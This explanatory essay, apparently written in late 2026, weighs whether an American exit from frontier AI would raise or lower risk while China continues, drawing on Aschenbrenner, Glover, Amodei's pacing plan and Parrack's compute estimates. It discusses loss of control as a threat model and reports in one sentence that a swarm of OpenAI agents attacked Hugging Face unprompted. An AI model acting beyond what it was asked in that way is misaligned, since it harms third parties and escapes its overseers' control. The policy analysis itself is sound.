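# Would a US withdrawal from frontier AI reduce or increase risk if China goes on?

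## What a US withdrawal would mean, and where the two countries stand

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The United States and China dominate its development. In the scenario considered here, American laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind stop building these systems, with no plan to resume. Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Alibaba continue working towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. The US withdrawal might reduce the total risk by removing one of the two main developers, or increase it by leaving China alone at the frontier.

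A US withdrawal would end some sources of risk and some protections against it, so its net effect is not obvious. American laboratories build systems that could themselves go wrong. They also make Chinese progress cheaper, because Chinese developers can learn from their models, methods and published results (fast-following), and in particular can train models on the outputs of stronger American ones (distillation). But American laboratories also study how to make AI safe, with access to the strongest models, and as long as they lead, no Chinese company or ministry will reach superintelligence first.

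### Four policies

Public argument about "stopping AI" often runs together four policies that differ in who stops, for how long and on what condition.

| Policy | Who stops or slows | For how long | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The US alone stops | For good, with no plan to resume | None; China takes no matching step |
| Unilateral pause | The US alone stops | For a time; it may resume | None that binds China |
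| Pacing | Developers run below full speed but go on building and deploying | As long as safety work needs the time | Safeguards keep up with capabilities |
| Joint halt | The US, China and others stop or limit work towards superintelligence | As long as the agreement holds | Each side stops because the others do |

A pause differs from a withdrawal mainly in how long it lasts. At the end of 2026, Chinese laboratories trail American ones by roughly half a year: ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months, and Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* puts it at around six. A short pause could end before that lead was gone, but an open-ended stop would use up any lead unless Chinese laboratories stalled as well. Evidence about the risk of a three-month delay is therefore a poor guide to the risk of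 a withdrawal, and vice versa.

Pacing is milder still. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the term its current meaning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Under his definition, training and technical progress continue, but companies must take enough time to align and safeguard their models and to let outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. ChinaTalk uses a more precise definition, which counts limits on a company's computing power, or on its use of AI to automate research, as pacing because they slow the growth of capabilities. It excludes a rule that would make companies hold finished models back for longer testing, since the laboratories would keep building at full speed internally.

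None of the four settles what happens to existing systems or to compute, the computing power, mainly from advanced chips, needed to train and run AI. A country could stop training new models and still let people use the chatbots they already have. It could also stop building frontier AI but refuse to sell its rival the chips for it, so anyone arguing for or against withdrawal has to state which chip policy would go with it.

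### Who asks for a withdrawal

Few prominent advocates of a halt want the United States to stop alone. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander, one speaker proposes a negotiated pause with mutual monitoring, and the other keeps replying as if he had proposed that America pause alone. Alexander quotes prominent advocates to show that they want a joint pause. PauseAI, which he calls the biggest activist group in the area, asks primarily for an international pause under a treaty that "also needs to be signed by China". Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a pause, writes in his book that he does not want any one country to give up AI research and fall behind. He wants enough major powers to declare themselves willing to halt that none of them loses by agreeing. David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a recent round of protests,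 proposes that company leaders agree to a conditional pause first, then the US and China, then the rest of the world.

Alexander is defending his own side here, and three quotations can't show what all supporters of a pause want. PauseAI's "primarily" also leaves a little room for other demands. Still, the people quoted are the ones opponents of a pause usually have in mind. Alexander challenges those opponents to name anyone who wants America to pause alone, and promises to criticise that person as hard as they do.

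Critics of the race with China do not call for withdrawal either. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds Amodei's case for the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", yet accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. Those who want Washington to act without waiting for Beijing propose less than withdrawal. ChinaTalk concludes that the US could regulate its own laboratories without an agreement and probably keep its lead. Perhaps the closest anyone in the industry comes to arguing for withdrawal is a conditional remark by Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, but says that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that AI can be built safely. Its American competitors would still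 remain.

Withdrawal is thus mostly the scenario that opponents of a slowdown argue against. It is still worth examining, because asking what would change if American frontier work stopped is a way to find out what that work contributes to both the danger and the protection against it.

### Two dangers

The first danger is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop it. The second is authoritarian control, in which the AI does what its owner wants, and the owner is a state that uses it to dominate others or make its own rule permanent. In the extreme, such a state could gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. It could also achieve entrenchment, making its rule so secure that the ordinary causes of political change no longer threaten it.

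Amodei writes in his September essay that refusing to build AI would either deprive humanity of what the technology could bring or leave it to authoritarian states, and that building it too fast would be "reckless". His company, Anthropic, argues in its policy paper on two scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI because political systems can shape the rules and norms that govern it. According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, worries about both loss of control and too much power in the hands of one person or company. An American laboratory could pose the second risk as easily as a Chinese ministry. Both men run companies that sell frontier AI, so an argument that their country must go on building it also serves their business. This interest does not refute the argument, but it is a reason to check it against other evidence.

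A step that lowers one danger may raise the other, because both depend on speed. Working carefully takes time, which gives a rival a chance to catch up. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called the objection that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct". He gave two reasons for staying ahead: he did not expect authoritarian governments to use powerful AI well, and he thought that without a lead the US would be in a racing dynamic. The second reason concerns safety as much as power, because a country that is ahead can use some of its lead to work more carefully without falling behind its rival. A supporter of withdrawal could reply that if the US left the race, it would no longer be pressing China to hurry.

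A little arithmetic shows what the answer depends on. Let L be the probability that people lose control of some powerful system, in whichever country its makers work. Let A be the probability that, if control holds, an authoritarian state ends up dominant. Count loss of control as a harm of 1, and authoritarian dominance as a fraction w of that. The expected harm is then

H = L + w(1 − L)A.

If, for illustration, L is 0.20, A is 0.10 and w is 0.5, then H is 0.24. A withdrawal that cut L to 0.15 and raised A to 0.50 would raise H to about 0.36. One that cut L to 0.05 and raised A to 0.30 would lower H to about 0.19. Nobody has measured these quantities, and a withdrawal might even raise L if the laboratories remaining at the frontier were less careful than those that had left.

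The formula also helps to explain why the people who most fear loss of control do not ask America to stop alone. For someone who thinks L is close to 1 whoever builds superintelligence, the term for authoritarian dominance almost disappears, but an American exit also achieves almost nothing, because L stays close to 1 unless China stops too.

### The politics of 2026

The debate moved from activists to the industry in the summer of 2026. Washington was already holding back some systems. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. On 28 July employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day it had 1,224 signatures and the endorsement of both OpenAI and Anthropic, as the blogger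 Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace progress deliberately across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for a slowdown as such. The request arose from a problem much like the one between the US and China. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the laboratories increasingly agreed that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that none could risk slowing down alone.

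Amodei's September essay turned the idea into a plan that starts with outside evaluators inside each company, then moves to coordination among democracies and finally with China. He said he had changed his views because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Altman said he agreed about the need to pace frontier AI development, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

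Governments did not agree. Within days, President Trump described the push for a slowdown as a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Kumari quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". European governments said that halting AI was not an option.

Even so, after Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in late September, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of every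 kind, so American statements about "SI" in this period do not refer to superintelligence as defined above, and the dialogue is not a negotiation over whether to build it.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The most concrete result was an understanding that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes Bessent's account of it and that of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which reported that Xi called on both countries to "ensure that AI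 remains under human control". On the same trip, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the US had to be careful with AI's "bad elements" but would oppose "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). New American restrictions on advanced chips were causing friction at the time.

The companies went further than their government. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, also reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found Anthropic improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. The delay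 was only partial because Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence might surpass people. Amodei called for federal law to make safety measures binding on every American developer. Trump and Xi expect to meet next in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

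## The case that the United States must keep building

A country that stops work on a technology does not thereby stop the technology. The usual case against an American withdrawal starts from that observation, and in its strongest form it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People can build superintelligence, perhaps soon.
2. If the United States does not build it, another country will, most likely China.
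3. Whoever builds it first gains great power over everyone else, perhaps permanently.
4. An authoritarian state would use that power worse than a democracy would.
5. So an American withdrawal would change who controls superintelligence, and for the worse, but would not change whether it exists.

The first three premises are empirical. Expert opinion offers some guidance on whether people can build superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put the chance that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%, and adds that many now expect this within a decade. Superintelligence would have to go well beyond that level. Whether China would build it depends on what its government and companies want and can do. Whether being first brings lasting power depends on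 how quickly a lead in AI turns into weapons and wealth. The premise about authoritarian states is partly empirical, since evidence can bear on how each kind of government would use superintelligence. But how much worse one outcome is than another is a moral judgement, which the weight w represents in the earlier formula for expected harm.

The conclusion also needs an assumption missing from the premises. It follows if withdrawal raises A, the probability of authoritarian dominance, and leaves L, the probability of loss of control, roughly unchanged. Someone could accept all four premises and still favour withdrawal, hoping that China would rush less without a rival and L would fall.

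### Aschenbrenner's essay

The classic statement of the argument is "The Free World Must Prevail," part of *Situational Awareness*, a long online essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He compares a lead in superintelligence to the coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's was. If there were an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors,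 he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough. He argues that the leader could even destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines with better sensors and building interceptors faster than the rival could build missiles.

The Gulf War shows the effect of a large lead in weapons that an army already has in the field. It is weaker evidence about how soon a lead in AI research would give an army such weapons, because even brilliant designs have to go through procurement and production. Rendall and colleagues take this point from sceptics of rapid change. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and other analysts who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

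In 2024 Aschenbrenner still had to persuade readers that China was a serious competitor. He acknowledged that its best models matched only those of second-tier American laboratories, but he expected China to catch up by building more than the United States and stealing American algorithms. China could already make chips that he considered good enough, though they cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. In a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. He thought that American algorithms might soon give as much advantage as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but that the laboratories guarded them so badly that China could easily steal them.

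This forecast relies partly on theft, which weakens the case against withdrawal. If American laboratories stopped, China would keep the methods it already had but would have no new American ones to steal, so it would need to discover the next ones itself. Aschenbrenner gives more reasons to think that China could keep up with a United States that goes on building than to think that it would reach superintelligence just as soon alone.

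Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence might never lose power. Some dictatorships have ended because soldiers refused to fire on a crowd or generals staged a coup. A police force and army of obedient robots would do neither, and AI systems could check every citizen for disloyalty. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, but he points to its record, including the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms and the aim of taking Taiwan. He also says that he does not know which values are right, and that he trusts free societies because they experiment and correct their errors. By that standard, an American superintelligence would be preferable only as long as Americans could still correct the people who controlled it.

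### Washington's versions

Official bodies have adopted the conclusion with much less of the reasoning. On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. The first, as MeriTalk reported, was that Congress should fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Although named after the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, the plan relied on private industry. In the online discussion *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), a reader quotes a passage recommending multiyear contracting authority and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The proposal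 still suited Congress three months later, when Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) described a broad wish in both parties to outcompete China and little interest in regulating the industry.

The Trump administration called its 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. Rendall and colleagues cite the plan as an example of how critics of regulation warn that the country could fall behind competitors, and quote the administration's declared aim of "global AI dominance". In September 2026, as calls for a slowdown spread, Trump insisted that "[w]e are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". A month earlier Mark Zuckerberg had stressed the importance of measures that speed up American innovation and slow down geopolitical rivals, and Meta, the company he heads, stands to gain from both.

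These statements are good evidence of American policy, but they assume that China is racing and that the winner will keep its advantage. Their conclusions also go beyond their premises. If abstaining would hand control to China, the United States has a reason to stay ahead, but it has a reason to go as fast as it can only if it would lose the lead by going slower.

### What a lead could buy

Aschenbrenner expects the intelligence explosion to be dangerous even in American hands. He thinks developers may need to stop for six months in the middle of it, or move a large share of their compute from making systems more capable to making them controllable. He argues that a country two years ahead could give up part of its lead to do this, while a country only two months ahead would keep going for fear of being overtaken. On this argument, as with Amodei's worry about a racing dynamic, the fear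 of losing control of AI becomes a reason for the United States to keep building.

The lead would also help the United States negotiate. Aschenbrenner considers an early arms-control treaty with China fanciful, because either side could break it in secret and gain a few months' advantage, which might be decisive. Arms control worked in the 1980s, he argues, because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could win by cheating. He would therefore delay a deal until China could see that it was going to lose. The United States would then promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. His precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which states that gave up the bomb received help with civilian nuclear power.

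Both uses draw on the same lead, so if American developers use most of it for a long safety delay, China has less reason to think that it has lost and to accept terms. The present lead is also only six to seven months, much less than the two years Aschenbrenner hoped for and barely enough for the single six-month delay he gives as an example. His argument for having a lead is therefore stronger than the case for relying on the current one. It gives Washington reason to widen that lead, for instance by tightening security at the laboratories, as he recommends.

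A lead improves safety only if whoever holds it uses the extra time to make AI safer. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, fear that officials in a race would accept a more than 10% risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind. Officials whose country is six months ahead may feel the same pressure if they believe those six months will decide who dominates the world.

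### "If I don't, someone else will"

The case for building relies on a much older excuse, that someone else will do the work if we refuse. "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", a 1975 paper by the British philosopher Jonathan Glover, examines this excuse (the Polish translation is Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*). Glover's main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he doesn't. British governments could defend arms sales to South Africa in the same way. Glover notes that the excuse covers almost anything, since someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer. Most people dismiss it for that reason. But anyone who judges actions by their consequences,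 as Glover does, finds it hard to answer, because refusing saves nobody if the same thing happens anyway.

Glover first separates this excuse from a similar one, that a person's contribution to a large harm is too small to matter. He replies to the similar excuse by imagining a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. If each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans, each has plainly done harm. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager could notice the loss that any one bandit causes, yet the whole village still goes hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. Applied to AI, his principle means that an engineer who speeds up the whole field by an hour has still contributed to whatever harm the speed causes. The principle doesn't answer the weapons scientist's excuse, which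 is that the total harm would be the same without him, not that his contribution is small.

People often answer the scientist by asking what would happen if everyone did as he does. Glover rejects this answer, partly because it could mislead a country in a nuclear stand-off. If the country ignored how others would react, it might conclude that it should disarm, since everyone would be safer if all countries did. But if it disarmed alone, its enemies might destroy it. Glover calls such conduct noble but says it gives up judging by consequences. Opponents of a US withdrawal make much the same argument about the United States and China.

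Glover puts more weight on side effects. The scientist who refuses can do something useful instead, while the person who takes the weapons job might not have done anything useful otherwise. Refusing may also weaken the standing of weapons research among the scientist's colleagues, and it lets him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If others follow him, this starts what Glover calls a spiral, in which each refusal makes the next more likely. These effects won't necessarily outweigh the reasons for taking the job. A famous scientist's refusal could change a profession, but an unknown scientist with a large family to feed might achieve very little by refusing.

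Some people would refuse even then, because they want no part in the wrong. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer's statement that lies may come into the world, but not through him. He tests it with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives and offer to free nineteen if a visitor will shoot one. Williams denies that the visitor obviously ought to accept. Glover replies that someone who refuses in order to keep himself free of guilt makes others suffer for it. This objection is stronger against a government than against an individual, because the people who would suffer include citizens the government has a duty to protect.

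Fairness raises another difficulty. Glover compares a man who stops helping to push a car, which makes the others push harder, with someone who does not vote when his party will win anyway, which burdens nobody. In his view, only the first is open to a charge of unfairness. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, objects that failing to do one's share may be unfair even when nobody else has to work harder. This objection matters more for a joint halt than for a withdrawal by one country, because a country has a share to do only when others are doing theirs.

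### When a substitute changes nothing

The excuse works completely only if the substitute would do the whole job, at the same time and with the same care. Suppose that going ahead would cause an expected harm of 1. Let q be the probability that a substitute does the work if the first developer refuses, and let k be the harm that the substitute's version would cause compared with the original. Refusal lowers the expected harm if

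qk < 1.

The weapons scientist assumes that q and k are both 1, so his refusal changes nothing. Those who want the United States to keep building assume that q is close to 1 and k is greater than 1, so withdrawal makes matters worse. If a Chinese superintelligence would do 1.5 times as much harm as an American one (k = 1.5), withdrawal lowers the expected harm only if q, the chance that China builds it alone, is below two thirds. The inequality leaves out delay. If China took ten years longer than the United States would have, safety researchers would have ten more years to work, but people would also wait that much longer for the benefits.

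Philosophers who write about the arms trade disagree about how often these conditions hold. When King Charles was Prince of Wales, he allegedly defended his appearance at a Dubai arms fair by saying that "if the UK doesn't sell [arms] someone else will". Christensen argues against this defence in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, on the grounds that such sales do harm the regimes' victims. *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* argues that Britain's sales to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen might be justified even if the war was not, because Britain, as the supplier, could limit the unjust harm that the Saudis did. American AI companies that claim to be the safer builders reason similarly, but their claim holds only if building gives them real influence and they use it.

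The strength of the excuse depends on who is refusing. A single researcher at a large laboratory is much like Glover's scientist, because the laboratory can usually hire someone almost as good. Her refusal makes more difference if she has rare skills or if colleagues follow her out. Replaceability also reduces how much good a person can claim to do by taking a job. MacAskill (2014) applies it to careers in charity, where someone who takes a job may only displace another capable applicant. A safety researcher who joins a frontier laboratory to do good likewise has to subtract the good that another applicant would have done in her place.

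A company is harder to replace than an employee, but if Anthropic closed, other American laboratories could hire its staff and serve its customers. The loss would be any extra care Anthropic takes compared with them. This gives a careful company a reason to stay in business, but every company can believe it is the careful one, and each has a financial motive to do so.

Only China comes close to being able to replace the United States, and it would probably do so late. Its laboratories trail even with American work to learn from, and nobody has seen how fast they would advance without it. A national withdrawal would therefore affect when superintelligence arrives more than one person's resignation would. It would also affect who builds it far more, because an American engineer who resigns is usually replaced by another American engineer, while the American industry's replacement would answer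 to the Chinese Communist Party. The case against withdrawal depends on the claim that someone worse would take over, which is strongest for a country, even though the claim that nothing would change is weakest there.

A US withdrawal would set an example for China, as racing does, but nobody knows how Chinese leaders would respond. They might feel less pressure to hurry, or they might see an opportunity. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, argues that Aschenbrenner's talk of national survival helps to bring about the dangerous world it describes. If Chinese officials read about a race for dominance in American essays and commission reports, they have more reason to enter one. The chance that China builds superintelligence, q, would then depend partly on what Americans do and say, but the case for building usually treats it as fixed.

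### The reply to Aschenbrenner

Rendall and colleagues reply most directly to Aschenbrenner's essay. They argue that the United States could lose a race for superintelligence, and that the race could lead to war or end in loss of control. They then list what Aschenbrenner has to assume for his plan to work. China must let the United States reach superintelligence without launching a preventive war. The United States must then be able to intimidate China into accepting its rules, or to overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. It must also want a safety regime at that point. And an American monopoly on superintelligence must not produce a dictator at home.

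Aschenbrenner writes that the incentives for a first strike will be "tremendous", and he wants to offer China a deal partly so that it does not attack in desperation. But he would make the offer only once it was clear that the United States would win, which is also when China would have most reason to strike. In their reply, Rendall and colleagues think that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that neither nuclear power is likely to attack the other over what looks like harmless research. They expect the risk to rise if one side could see that an intelligence explosion was under way on the other side.

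The reply about what Washington wants relies on the Trump administration's record, which shows much interest in dominance and little in whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended. The new dialogue with Beijing changes that record only slightly. Trump's successors could take a different view, so this objection applies more to the present government than to American leadership in general.

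The point about dictators at home is harder for Aschenbrenner to answer, because he partly concedes it. He writes that anyone who holds superintelligence will find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition, and he hopes that the American constitutional tradition will prevail. Yet his argument requires only that the risk of permanent tyranny be lower in a country with courts, elections and a free press than in one ruled by a single party, not that an American monopoly be safe. That seems likely at the start of a race but less certain at the end, when whoever commanded the superintelligence would have the means to ignore courts, elections and the press.

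If these objections succeed, they count against racing, but an opponent of racing can still reject withdrawal. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to win such a race now, and they want the United States to avoid provoking one. They recommend that the United States put safety first, both alone and in cooperation with China, and share any method that makes AI reliably do what its makers intend. As a precedent, they cite the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share such a method and to adopt it. American researchers would find it harder to develop such a method if the United States had stopped building the systems they would need to test it on.

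## The case for slowing down while staying ahead

Some people want democracies to lead in AI partly so that those countries can give up some of the lead to make AI safer. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a long lead first, then use part of it for safety during an intelligence explosion. Dario Amodei now wants American companies to start slowing down immediately, while the US government makes it harder for China to catch up.

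### Amodei's plan

Amodei used to see little point in a slowdown. When people first proposed one, in 2023, models could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how AI goes wrong. He believes that if a slowdown gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability, alignment work in that time could greatly reduce the risk.

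Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order. In the first, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access an employee has. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how they are trained. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. Without evaluators, outsiders could not tell whether a company that had promised to slow down was doing so, though evaluators do not slow anyone down by themselves. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors, and in November Amodei wrote that it had begun working with such evaluators.

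In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competition law can forbid such agreements between rivals, so Amodei wants an antitrust waiver, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express. The Indian Express reported that he also wants companies to set voluntary standards while legislatures work on laws. By November he had outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a general duty to pace the frontier, and speed limits to stop AI from taking over all the work of building its successors.

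The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. The New Indian Express describes four levels of agreement, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei's model for this is SALT, the Cold War agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles. The columnist objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the building could tell the difference, but China would have to let them in.

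In a passage quoted in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (Qian), Amodei writes that if China does not slow down, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because beyond that point Chinese projects running at full speed would pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. He also wants stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation. Even so, he told CBS News that a China that refused to slow down was the "toughest dilemma" for his proposal, according to *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* (Chen).

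He hopes for an extra year or two, but the present American lead is about half a year. That isn't enough unless export controls lengthen the lead, China slows down too, or American laboratories can work so much faster than Chinese ones that they can slow down without being overtaken.

Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies in 2024. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* describes it as a closed group of states that coordinate regulation, share advanced chips with trusted partners and keep those chips from adversaries. In its statement on the Paris AI summit, Anthropic also insisted that democracies lead in AI, so that authoritarian countries could not use it to dominate the world militarily. The September essay keeps the coalition and the chip controls but adds a use for the lead they protect. Anthropic described a diplomatic side to that use in its paper on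 2028, arguing that the US would be most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it had defended its advantage in compute.

### Parrack's arithmetic

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published in October by the research organisation Forethought, makes the most detailed argument that the US can slow down and stay ahead. Parrack assumes that pacing, for example by capping the compute that laboratories spend on research, is good for safety, and asks only whether it would harm American national security. He says he began unsure, but came to think that any harm seems tolerable because America's main advantage is in compute, where its lead is worth years, rather than in research, where it is worth months.

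Before discussing compute, Parrack gives two reasons why a slower pace might sacrifice less than it seems. The first is that accidents also take time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months by October, so a steadier pace might bring the company just as far, though one company's bad summer is weak evidence for this. The second reason is espionage. If China can steal a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are all anyone needs to run a copy), an American lead can vanish overnight. Citing RAND research from 2024, Parrack says the laboratories are not on course to withstand a state's spies. A slower pace would give them time to improve their security, but only if they used it for that.

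His argument about compute begins with an estimate that the United States has about nine times as much as China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the American share of compute capacity at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%, a ratio of about 6.4. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a ratio of 10, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives roughly 16. All four estimates give the United States a large advantage, but the highest is two and a half times the lowest.

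No single company has all the American compute, so Parrack next compares laboratories. He estimates that a leading American one has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which lets it run more experiments at once and more AI systems that do research themselves. Research does not speed up by the same factor, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack suggests a gain of "something like 1.9x" if both laboratories have equally capable AI. This is consistent with research speed growing with the square root of compute, since √3.5 is about 1.87.

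If the 1.9 figure is right, slowing down would provide much of the time that Amodei wants. If a leading American laboratory slowed to the pace of its Chinese counterpart, 12 months of work would take about 23, leaving 11 extra months for safety without any loss of the lead. On equal terms, it would need only as much research compute as the Chinese laboratory, or about 29% of its own (1/3.5), and could use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. Parrack also offers a more cautious version, in which the Americans use twice as much compute for research as the Chinese and their lead grows.

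The result depends heavily on how research speed grows with compute, which is the least certain step in the chain. If speed grew with the fourth root of compute instead of the square root, the American laboratory would be only about 1.4 times as fast, and slowing to the Chinese pace would yield about four extra months instead of 11. The record also gives some reason to doubt that American laboratories are nearly twice as fast. If they were, they should be pulling steadily ahead, yet 80,000 Hours finds Chinese models still about six months behind, almost two years after DeepSeek's success made many people think that China had caught up. Fast-following may explain this, if Chinese laboratories make up for slower research by learning from American work.

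Parrack's other use for compute is deployment. Even if American and Chinese models were equally good, he argues, the US could run about nine times as many of them, as workers in the economy and as defenders against cyberattack. It would have a still greater advantage if both countries spent the same amount on research. Let r be the ratio of American to Chinese compute, and s the share of Chinese compute that goes into research. After both countries have spent that same amount, the compute left to the US exceeds China's by a factor of

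(r − s)/(1 − s).

With r = 9 and s = 0.5, the result is Parrack's figure of 17. RAND's ratio gives about 12, and a ratio of 16 gives 31. These results assume that American companies together devote no more to research than China does. If four American laboratories each matched the whole Chinese research effort, the figure of 17 would fall to 14, still a large advantage. But quantity makes up for quality only up to a point. Seventeen mediocre programmers may not find the flaw that one excellent attacker does, so the deployment argument depends on keeping American models at least close to the Chinese ones.

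### Three ways it could fail

Parrack considers three objections. One is that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. His figure of 3.5 compares single companies, but the Chinese state could order its companies to work together. If the leading Chinese laboratory held a fifth of the country's compute, its American rival would have only 0.7 times the Chinese total, less than a Chinese national project could have. Parrack believes that each American frontier laboratory could match half of China's compute with a small fraction of its own, but in this example it would need about 70%. The United States as a whole would still have nine times as much compute as China. But American companies would also have to work together to use that compute for research, and an antitrust waiver that only let them agree on limits would not be enough.

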